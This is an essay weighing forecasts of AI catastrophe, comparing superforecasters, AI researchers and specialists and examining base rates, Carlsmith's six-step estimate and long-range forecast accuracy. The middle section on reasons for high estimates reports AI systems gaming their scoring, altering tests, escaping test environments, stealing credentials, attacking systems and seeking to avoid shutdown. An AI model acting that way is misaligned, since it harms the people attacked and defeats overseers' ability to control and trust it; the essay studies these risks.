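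**The arguments for worry are untested.** Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some experts based forecasts on Ord's book, and superforecasters replied that Ord was just "one random philosopher" whose opinion was not evidence. Another team objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that AI will probably kill everyone, was extremely confident, made unsupported claims and had a record of wrong predictions.

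The superforecaster's objection to merely copying someone else's number is fair, but it doesn't answer Ord's reasons for that number. No experiment could directly test whether an AI more capable than any yet built would turn on humanity. That should make people less sure of any forecast, but it supports a low one only if they already have grounds to start low.

### Which history to count

The usual reason for starting with a low probability is that nothing like this has happened before. An event's base rate is how often it has occurred in a set of comparable past cases, which forecasters call its reference class. One XPT team argued that the base rate alone made the death of a tenth of humanity very unlikely.

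If an event has never happened, its observed frequency is zero, but few people would put its probability at exactly zero. Laplace's rule of succession is one way to get a number. Suppose there has been no global catastrophe in n years, and that every possible yearly chance seemed equally plausible beforehand. The chance of at least one in the next m years is then

m / (n + m + 1)

From the end of 2022 to the end of 2100, m is 78. The rule also works for inventions: if none of n earlier inventions caused a global catastrophe, the chance that the next one will is 1 / (n + 2). Assuming that no event so far has met the threshold, the results are:

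| Reference class | Chance of a global catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5,000 years of recorded history | 1.5% by 2100 |
| The last 2,000 years | 3.8% by 2100 |
| The 77 years since 1945 | 50% by 2100 |
| 20 major inventions | 4.5% from the next one |
| 1,000 inventions | 0.1% from the next one |

The answers range from 0.1% to 50%, although none of the classes contains a catastrophe. The 50% is not a reason for alarm, because it comes almost entirely from the starting assumption, which 77 years without a catastrophe can't change much. But someone who thinks the world changed fundamentally in 1945, when people first had weapons that might kill on this scale, can't simply use the 5,000 years before that instead. The rows for periods of history also cover catastrophes from every cause, not only AI.

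The choice between 20 inventions and 1,000 depends on what AI resembles. The longer list is appropriate if AI is one more useful machine, like the tractor or the telephone, and the shorter one if it belongs with the few inventions that gave people a new kind of power, such as the atomic bomb. Neither list helps much if the worry is that AI will act on its own aims, because no invention on either list could do that. Base rates can't settle which comparison is right, because forecasters have to choose one before they know which cases to count.

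The XPT's participants disagreed about base rates even when they had a long historical record. Williams reports that for pathogens killing more than 1% of humanity within five years, teams estimated a yearly chance of between 0.1% and 0.5%, depending on the period they chose and which epidemics they counted. Over 78 years, those rates imply a 7.5% to 32% chance of at least one such pathogen. Most forecasters then went below the base rate because medicine has improved so much. For biological weapons, the base rate was usually zero if they counted only successful attacks, but some participants wanted to include attempted or suspected attacks.

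Base rates were more useful for natural dangers such as asteroids, for which evidence goes back millions of years. Superforecasters and experts gave almost identical figures for extinction from such causes, around 0.004% by 2100. This suggests that the experts did not tend to give higher figures for every risk, and that the two groups disagreed where they had less historical evidence.

Using history to estimate the chance of extinction has a further problem. If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to record it, so people will always find a history without human extinction, whether the danger was small or they were lucky. This matters much less for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, since the survivors could record them.

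### What the superforecasters knew

The superforecasters earned their title by predicting things like elections, protests and the price of gold. Karger accepted that they may not have known enough about the dangers covered in the XPT to judge them well. If so, the fact that the experts didn't persuade them is weak evidence against the experts' arguments, because the superforecasters may not have fully understood those arguments.

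Participants' accounts give some support to this criticism. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled that one forecast about pandemics took around 90 minutes, and that reading up on an unfamiliar field took a long time. Other people's notes often seemed hastily written, and feedback could take more than a week, by which time this participant had forgotten the details. The participant described the team as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Another participant doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects, and had wanted to set up calls to find out why people disagreed.

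The study also lost 51% of its experts, compared with 19% of its superforecasters. Superforecasters in the later stages would therefore have had fewer experts to argue with, and those who remained may not have been typical of the experts who started.

More time might not have made much difference, though. In the 2023 project, the sceptics argued at length with people who were worried about AI, and both sides barely changed their views.

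Those who trust the superforecasters can reply that people who worry about AI risk are more likely to become experts in it. Suppose 1,000 computer scientists read the arguments about AI risk. Fifty are convinced and put the risk at 20%, and the other 950 put it at 0.5%. If 40 of the convinced and 20 of the rest go into AI safety, the median estimate in the field will be 20%, even though 95% of those who read the arguments put the risk at 0.5%.

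The XPT's experts were selected in a somewhat similar way. The organisers advertised on a forum for effective altruists and approached organisations that work on existential risk. According to figures one commenter quoted from the full report, about 42% of the experts, across all fields, had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. When a reader asked about the biological experts, Williams replied that they were probably more worried than people at an ordinary health security conference.

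Selection can also work in the other direction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the most worried experts may have stayed away because they would rather reduce the danger than forecast it. Three superforecasters declined his invitation because they thought the experts were wrong and that they would not enjoy the questions. If many others declined for the same reasons, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general, and 2.13% overstates the wider group's estimate.

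Knowing why people entered a field also doesn't show that they are wrong. In the example above, the 50 who were convinced may have been the only ones who read the arguments carefully. Selection is a good reason not to treat the experts' 12% as the view of everyone who understands AI, but it doesn't show whether the true figure is higher or lower.

The superforecasters' lack of knowledge about AI most weakens their claim that powerful AI will come late. On the AI questions that now have answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters had underestimated progress by more than the experts had. That lack of knowledge matters less for the claims that governments will respond to warnings or that armies will fight back. Machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of either, and people with a good record of forecasting elections and protests may well judge them better.

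## The case for a substantial probability

Many AI researchers, and most people who specialise in AI safety, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at several per cent or much higher. In the latest survey by the research project AI Impacts, the median AI researcher gave 10%. When leading figures in AI safety and existential risk answered a similar question in February 2026, their median was 25%.

Both surveys asked about permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. The XPT's questions counted only deaths, so the different definitions may explain part of the gap between these figures and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction.

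### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts surveyed recently published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In its broadest question about catastrophe, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces, it asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question sets no deadline, so an answer covers a catastrophe in the year 3000 as well as one in 2030.

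The last two surveys compare as follows:

| | Autumn 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 38% to 51%, depending on the wording | 51%, across three wordings combined |
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2047 | 2042 |

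*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The survey asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be, and the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Grace notes in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025) that four versions of the risk question produced similar medians in 2023, three of 5% and one of 10%.

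AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026. The answers therefore predate nearly two years of progress in AI. The figures in the table come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

The median doubled between the two surveys, but this probably overstates the change in opinion, since the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few people change their minds. In the combined 2024 answers, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave at least 10%. If 30 of those who did had said 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%.

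The researchers also disagree widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the lower and upper quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1% and 25%, with some answers as high as 100%, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. Still, three-quarters of the answers were at least 1%, so on this evidence only a minority of the researchers who replied think the risk is vanishingly small.

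Some high estimates come from people who are optimistic about AI. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. It is consistent to expect AI to cure diseases and raise living standards and also to think it might end in disaster.

Extinction is not most researchers' main concern, though. Portfolio cites a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. In the December 2024 survey, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. A researcher may assign a 10% probability to a catastrophe at some unknown date and still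 consider deepfakes more pressing this year.

They were also split on which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic: 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. Opinion may have shifted, but differences in the sample or the question could also explain the change.

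### Do mainly the worried reply?

About 90% of the researchers AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 did not reply. A commenter under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had already objected to the previous survey's 15% response rate. She argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks, so they may never have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently from those who did.

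Differences in who replied could greatly change the December 2024 median of 10%. About a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less. If researchers with such low estimates were a third as likely to reply as everyone else (say, 5% replied, compared with 15% of the others), they would make up half of the researchers AI Impacts contacted, and the median for everyone contacted would be about 1%.

AI Impacts tried to keep this gap small. In 2023 it offered respondents $50, which gives unworried people a reason to take part, and revealed little about the survey's contents before people agreed to take it. It also checked for signs of bias in which questions respondents skipped and found none. That check cannot detect bias caused by researchers ignoring the invitation. A true median somewhat below 10% seems likely enough, but a median far below 1% would require a very large difference between those who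 replied and those who did not.

An audience that did choose to take part because of the subject gave much higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people attending an event on AI risk at Harvard University. Before the event began, their mean answer to a version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The Harvard question differed slightly and was asked more than two years later, but most of the gap probably reflects who chose to attend.

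The AI Impacts sample may also leave out some of the more worried researchers. Leading AI companies publish less than they used to at the conferences the survey samples from, so their staff are probably underrepresented. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical than company researchers that AI progress would become explosive. If company researchers also think catastrophe is more likely, underrepresenting them lowers the survey's figures.

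### Specialists, company researchers and forecasters

The February 2026 survey went to participants in that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. Fifty-nine agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. These estimates covered any cause, although most participants would have had AI in mind.

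The median answer was 25%, so the lower half of the answers averaged at most 25%, and the upper half must have averaged at least 43% to bring the overall mean to 34%. Even at a gathering of people who work on this danger, many put the risk at one in four or less, while others thought catastrophe about as likely as not.

Few people who put the risk at 0.1% would attend such a summit, so the 25% figure cannot represent the opinion of everyone who has studied the arguments. It does show that high estimates are normal among specialists. A commenter on *existential risk from ai survey results*, an older survey of AI safety researchers, likewise noted that its estimates were well above those of AI Impacts' respondents.

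Several current and former AI company researchers published personal estimates in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists the conditions attached to these figures, which make them hard to compare. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the probability of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% but no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

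Williams's 70% assumes no regulation or slowdown. If he thought there was an even chance of either happening, and that this would cut the risk to 10%, his overall probability would be 40%. In that case, a headline that gave the 70% without the condition would almost double his estimate.

Irving made his estimate in a series of video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and accepts that they are not representative. A disproportionate number came from safety teams. The interviews show that some well-informed insiders are very worried, but not how common that worry is among insiders.

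A 10% estimate can also refer to a much smaller disaster. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts in a study by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years if nobody adds further safeguards. They counted anything that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The threshold for a global catastrophe is about 800 times as many deaths, and a cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

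Some forecasters with excellent records also give high probabilities for the larger disaster. In 2022 Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters who have won public competitions, gave a combined estimate of about 25% that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, and 38% that it would cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The XPT superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 1% under a similar assumption about AGI, though their question did not cover disempowerment.

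Samotsvety's members have closer ties to effective altruism than most superforecasters do, which may explain some of the difference. Their track record, like the superforecasters', comes from short-term questions. But their estimates make it hard to argue that all good general forecasters will end up near 2%.

### The reasons for high estimates

Those who give high estimates expect AI systems to become much more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that progress need not stop at the human level, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, pointed out that people have never created beings that might soon be smarter than they are. He called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within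 a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

Progress could also speed up if AI systems take over AI research, because each generation of systems would help build a successor that is better at that research. Twenty of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Progress that fast would leave little time to learn from the smaller accidents that optimists in the XPT counted on.

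Greater ability would matter less if developers could be sure what goals their systems had. Developers train a modern AI model by giving it tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting the numbers inside it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, rather than by writing goals into it. Many different goals could lead to the same scores, so developers can't tell from the scores alone which goals a model has.

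Suppose a company trains a model to fix faults in software and scores it by whether the software passes tests. The result could be a model that aims to fix the faults or one that aims to pass the tests. The two behave identically as long as fixing the software is the easiest way to pass. If the second model later finds that it can alter the tests, it will, and its earlier good behaviour will have given no warning. A capable model with the wrong aim would also have reasons to gain money and computing power and to avoid being switched off, because these help with almost any aim.

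Researchers have seen early versions of this problem. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* describes an experiment with a model that had been able to exploit weaknesses in its scoring during training. In later tests, it broke out of a simulated sealed environment, stole credentials and attacked computer systems to complete its task. Then, in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a real test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part. SMARTmania reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test scored them and to game it.

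The attack is good evidence that training can produce systems that pursue a score by harmful means, even outside a simulation. It is much weaker evidence that such systems could overpower humanity, since the agents were pursuing a test result and people regained control. Hubinger says the risk from today's models is low. He is concerned that researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning systems far more capable than people, and are not clearly on course to find one.

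Companies may deploy such systems anyway. Coxon describes OpenAI and Anthropic as locked in a race, each fearing that a rival will carry on if it slows down. A company might believe that releasing a system early carries a 2% chance of disaster, but that its competitor will release a similar system next month regardless. By waiting, the company would lose its lead and barely reduce the danger, so even a cautious company has a reason to go ahead. Irving is less willing to excuse the companies and thinks they could stop on their own.

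The optimists in the XPT expected people to refuse to hand critical systems to AI. David Krueger, who runs the AI safety non-profit Evitable, thinks the handover has already begun. He told the Los Angeles Times for *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people are delegating more and more decisions to AI, "including life-or-death decisions like who to kill in a war". But in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. That gives some support to those who expect society to respond to warnings, although the call may not lead to a slowdown.

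Finally, there may be no second chance to make AI safe. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by investigating crashes and correcting the faults they found. This would not work if the first serious accident left a hostile AI system in control, because nobody could then correct it. Testing weaker systems first helps only if stronger ones behave the same way. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

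People who assign a substantial probability to an AI catastrophe take little reassurance from the long history without catastrophes, because throughout it humans were the most capable actors and had time to learn from mistakes. But this argument only removes a reason for a very low estimate, and doesn't establish whether the probability should be 5% or 50%.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew on these reasons to estimate the chance that advanced AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and persuasion, and that can make plans with an understanding of how the world works. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

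| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
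| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. It leaves out catastrophes after 2070 and those in which people misuse AI that works as they intend, so anyone who accepts every number in the table should give a higher probability for all AI catastrophes by 2100.

Small differences at each step can produce a large difference in the total probability. If someone's probabilities are ten percentage points higher than Carlsmith's at each of the first five steps, the total is 12%; if they are ten points lower, it is 1.8%. Two people who are never more than 20 points apart on any step can therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of more than six. Disagreement may be spread across the steps in this way rather than concentrated in one, which may be one reason why months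 of argument in the XPT changed so few minds.

In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%. Expecting powerful AI sooner cannot explain the whole increase, because the total would be only 7.9% even if the first step were certain. He must also have become more pessimistic about at least one later step. For example, raising the two 40% steps to 57% would be enough to bring the total to 10.4%.

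Forecasters are also known to have trouble fully imagining that all the earlier steps in a long chain like this have happened. By the fifth step, the forecaster has to picture a world where capable systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage despite people's precautions. If she is still thinking of today's world, in which companies can switch a model off, 40% may be too low. It could also be too high, since damage on that scale might persuade governments to act together.

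### Distributions in place of single values

Alex Bates objected to the single values in Carlsmith's table. The table gives the third step a probability of 40%, but well-informed people might say anything from 5% to 90%. In *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), he collected people's estimates for Carlsmith's steps and treated the estimates for each step as a distribution. A computer then repeatedly drew one value for each step at random and multiplied the values, which produced a wide range of possible risks.

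Most of the results were low, because a single low value in the chain makes the whole product small. Bates's central estimate was about 1.6%. He concluded that the risk is probably below 3%, with a small chance that it is much higher.

For example, suppose a chain has two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, so it averages 50%. Multiplying the two averages gives 25%. If the steps are independent, the four equally likely combinations have products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, with a median of 9% and a mean of 25%.

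So the distributions have not made a catastrophe less likely. The chance of a single event is its average chance across the possible worlds, weighted by how probable each world is. For independent steps, this always equals the product of the steps' average probabilities. Bates's 1.6% is lower because he used the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, one converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds, takes the nth root, where n is the number of values, and converts the result back to a probability. In the example this gives 12.5%, half the true chance.

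Bates borrowed his method from research on why we have not found alien civilisations. In that research, multiplying single values gives the expected number of civilisations in the galaxy. This average can be 100 even when there is a large chance that there are none, because a small chance of a very large number raises it. The method therefore changes the answer in that research, but not in Carlsmith's case, because his calculation already gives the probability that an event happens.

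Critics also objected that Bates drew the value for each step independently. Someone who thinks it is very hard to give AI systems the right goals will probably also expect deployed systems to misbehave and doubt that people could correct them in time. So if the third step should have a high value, the fourth and fifth probably should too. Carlsmith's use of conditional probabilities doesn't remove this problem, because uncertainty about one can still be correlated with uncertainty about the next.

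In the two-step example, suppose the values always move together, so that both are 10% or both are 90%:

| | Possible products | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps vary independently | 1%, 9%, 9%, 81% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Steps move together | 1%, 81% | 41% | 17% |

Both averages rise. Real opinions about Carlsmith's steps are unlikely to be perfectly correlated, but if they are correlated to any significant degree, Bates's method understates the risk on both measures.

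His work is more useful for thinking about how estimates could change. Suppose a forecaster's 5% risk estimate averages many possible worlds where the risk is low and a few where it is very high. If she expects researchers to find out by 2040 which kind of world this is, she should think it likely that her estimate will be well below 5% by then, and lower her forecast that AI will still count as a global catastrophic risk.

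## The case that such long-range figures tell us little

Some critics give little weight to the low or the high estimates. In their view, nobody has shown that people can forecast rare events decades ahead, so a figure of 2% or 25% may depend more on how the question was asked than on the danger.

### The record of long-range forecasts

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to find out how accurate past forecasts had been when made at least ten years ahead. He wanted to know how far the foundation Open Philanthropy could rely on such forecasts in making grants. He looked for studies of large collections of old forecasts and commissioned a new study, but learned little from any of them.

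Many of the old forecasts were too vague to mark right or wrong. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast would be. Some forecasts were precise, but the data needed to check them were missing. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so Muehlhauser couldn't tell whether someone who was right half the time had been overconfident. He also usually couldn't compare the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, so forecasters could have looked skilled just by making easy forecasts.

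Today's forecasts of AI catastrophe avoid some of these problems because they give probabilities and usually define the event. But they are too recent to have a long record. In his earlier research, Tetlock asked experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. When he published the results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones. He later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", but Muehlhauser checked the scores and found a smaller drop than he had expected from that description.

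The tournaments in which superforecasters earned their name provide evidence about forecasts made roughly a year ahead, a very short time compared with the 78 years between the XPT and 2100. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary participants did roughly as well as chance, but superforecasters did substantially better. Superforecasters were also about as accurate then as they were 125 days before closing, which gives some reason to think their accuracy declines slowly.

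Forecasting websites offer much more data. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav analysed about 48,000 values of the Metaculus community prediction and 44,000 individual forecasts from PredictionBook, a less formal site. niplav measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

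If accuracy falls with distance, Brier scores should rise with the time left until the answer. The correlations were close to zero:

| Correlation between time and Brier score | Metaculus | PredictionBook |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing all forecasts | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Comparing whole questions | −0.01 | −0.05 |

Distance may matter more than this seems to suggest, because people ask different kinds of questions about the distant future, and some of those may be easier. For example, it is easier to say whether France will exist in ten years than who will win a close election next month. When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, those made later were generally more accurate.

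The data also stop far short of 2040, when Question 1538 will have been open for 21 years. The longest Metaculus forecast in the set covered less than four years, and half covered about four months or less. niplav tried to estimate the range at which Metaculus forecasts become no better than guessing, and got 3.6 years with one type of curve and 75 days with another. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports that only eight Metaculus questions could be scored five years before they resolved.

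On the 13 AI questions that could be scored a year ahead, the Metaculus community prediction had an average Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Metaculus has reported a better score of 0.207 on 64 AI questions. It considers this far better than chance because it suspects that AI questions are unusually hard.

Dillon (2021), in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, found that events on both sites tended to happen less often than forecasters expected, and the gap seemed to grow the further ahead the forecast was made. For PredictionBook forecasts made more than five years ahead, he fitted a formula that turns a forecast of 50% into 32%. He did not intend it as a correction for other forecasts, and it gives a number below zero for the XPT experts' 12% chance of a global catastrophe from AI. Still, this bias is some reason to be more suspicious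 of high estimates than of low ones.

Even after a forecast's end date has passed, the outcome may not show which group was right. Suppose the world reaches 2100 without a global catastrophe from AI. The superforecasters gave that outcome a 97.87% chance and the AI experts gave it 88%, so it would favour the superforecasters by only 1.11 to 1 (0.9787 / 0.88). Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right would then give the superforecasters a 53% chance. A catastrophe would favour the experts by 5.6 to 1, but knowing which group was right would be of little use by then.

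Reaching 2040 safely would tell us even less. On its own, it would give people little reason to stop rating the risk as serious.

### Forecasts that already have answers

A quicker test is whether people who forecast well over a few years give high or low estimates of long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

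Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
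| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four results are not independent tests, because general improvement in language models contributed to all of them. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but if the results count as a single test, the averages favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

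The experts did worse on climate technology. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the domain experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts' forecast of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. Perhaps experts simply expect fast progress in their own fields, which was right for AI and wrong for these climate technologies.

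Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual participants were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming nothing will change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks.

Neither side can use these results to claim that the better forecasters agree with it. The superforecasters did not have a better record than the experts, and the experts' more accurate forecasts of AI progress do not show that they are right about catastrophe.

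This is a weak test, though, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and nearly everyone scores well on those. With so few informative questions, the test could have missed a real link between accuracy and worry. More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has said that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

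In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating AI progress. The evidence is less clear for forecasts of how widely people will use AI or how much harm it will do. Correcting only for the speed of progress might not change the risk estimates much, since the XPT superforecasters' median probability of extinction was only 1% even when they assumed AGI by 2070.

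### The same question in different words

The XPT's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100, close to the tournament experts' 6% for extinction from any cause. In a follow-up survey, the organisers gave people from the same sample examples of low-probability events and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". The median fell to about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

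The organisers changed two things at once, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the examples and how much from the use of odds. Either way, the result suggests that many respondents had no settled probability in mind. Someone who thinks extinction is "possible but very unlikely" may write 5% on one form and 1 in 15 million on another, and mean the same thing by both.

The format probably affects superforecasters and experts less than the public, because superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities and many experts had settled views before the tournament. But the published comparison covers only the public, and even a much smaller effect would matter. If a change of format lowered the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI by a factor of a thousand, the new estimate would be about 1 in 260,000.

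Earlier estimates can influence people in the same way that examples do. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. One participant, who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many others treated Ord's 10% as the most extreme answer they could respectably give.

Surveys of AI researchers have similar problems. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. When the question specified that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause this outcome, the median was 10%. Loss of control is one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The second wording may have produced a higher figure because it describes a particular failure, which is easier to imagine.

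The researchers' answers about timing were even harder to reconcile. They gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the full automation of human labour at 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so it is difficult to see why machines that could do every task would need another 69 years to do every job.

These effects are a good reason not to take the difference between 5% and 10% seriously, but they do less to explain the disagreement between the XPT's groups. The experts' median for extinction from AI was eight times the superforecasters', though both groups answered the same question in the same format. Wording could explain that gap only if it affected one group much more than the other.

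### Forecasts that do not fit together

Metaculus's forecasts can be hard to reconcile too. At one point its users put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.3%. Meanwhile, the community prediction in the *Ragnarök Question Series* implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by at least 95%, and the Metaculus prediction implied 3.66%. All three figures cover every cause, including AI.

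The forecasts don't strictly contradict one another, since the survivors of a 95% fall in population might recover. But the community figures imply that only about one near extinction in 40 would end in extinction (0.3 / 12.16), and the Metaculus prediction implies about one in 12. Someone who expects people in remote places to survive almost anything could accept these ratios.

Metaculus users put the existential risk from AGI at between 9.3% and 50%, depending on when it arrives, which is hard to reconcile with a 0.3% chance of extinction. If AGI is almost certain to arrive by 2100 and any catastrophe would follow before the end of the century, then even at 9.3%, about 97% of the risk would have to come from catastrophes that leave some people alive. Forecasters might believe that AI would usually disempower people without killing them all, but it is more likely that many of them never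 compared the questions.

Many of them could not have made the comparison, because they had answered only one of the questions. The site could partly fix this by asking the same people every question and showing them what their combined answers imply.

One XPT participant recalled teammates who thought an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because the second period includes the first. Another teammate had estimated that fewer than 100 people would live in all of the future. Such answers suggest that some participants weren't taking much care.

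### Points that nobody will collect

A good scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy. Suppose a Metaculus user thinks the chance of human extinction by 2100 is q, and enters a forecast of p. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p equals q. But she will never receive the penalty for being wrong about human survival, because after extinction there would be nobody to score the question. The first part of the formula then disappears, leaving (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p is zero. Whatever she believes, she maximises her score by entering the lowest forecast the site allows. Metaculus users have joked about doing exactly this.

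The distortion is smaller for a global catastrophe, which most people could survive. Say she would care about her points v times as much after a catastrophe as she would without one. Her best forecast is then

p = vq / (vq + 1 − q)

If a forecaster believes the risk of a catastrophe is 10% but would care half as much about her score if it happened, she should enter about 5.3%. If she would care equally either way, she should enter 10%.

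In practice, few people are likely to lie for points awarded in 2100. One forum user estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus will exist then, a 1% chance that a given user will be alive, and a 15% chance that the user will still care, which multiply to about 1 in 11,000. Even a slight wish to be honest would outweigh such a small expected reward.

But the same calculation means that the points give nobody a reason to spend a weekend studying AI safety before forecasting. The reward for question 1538 is less remote, since most of today's users should still be alive in 2040, but it is fourteen years away. People who forecast carefully on such questions probably do so because they find them interesting or important.

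The XPT's reciprocal scoring partly solves this problem, because the organisers can pay participants within months for predicting one another's forecasts. To predict a well-informed group's answer, participants have to learn the arguments the group is likely to find convincing.

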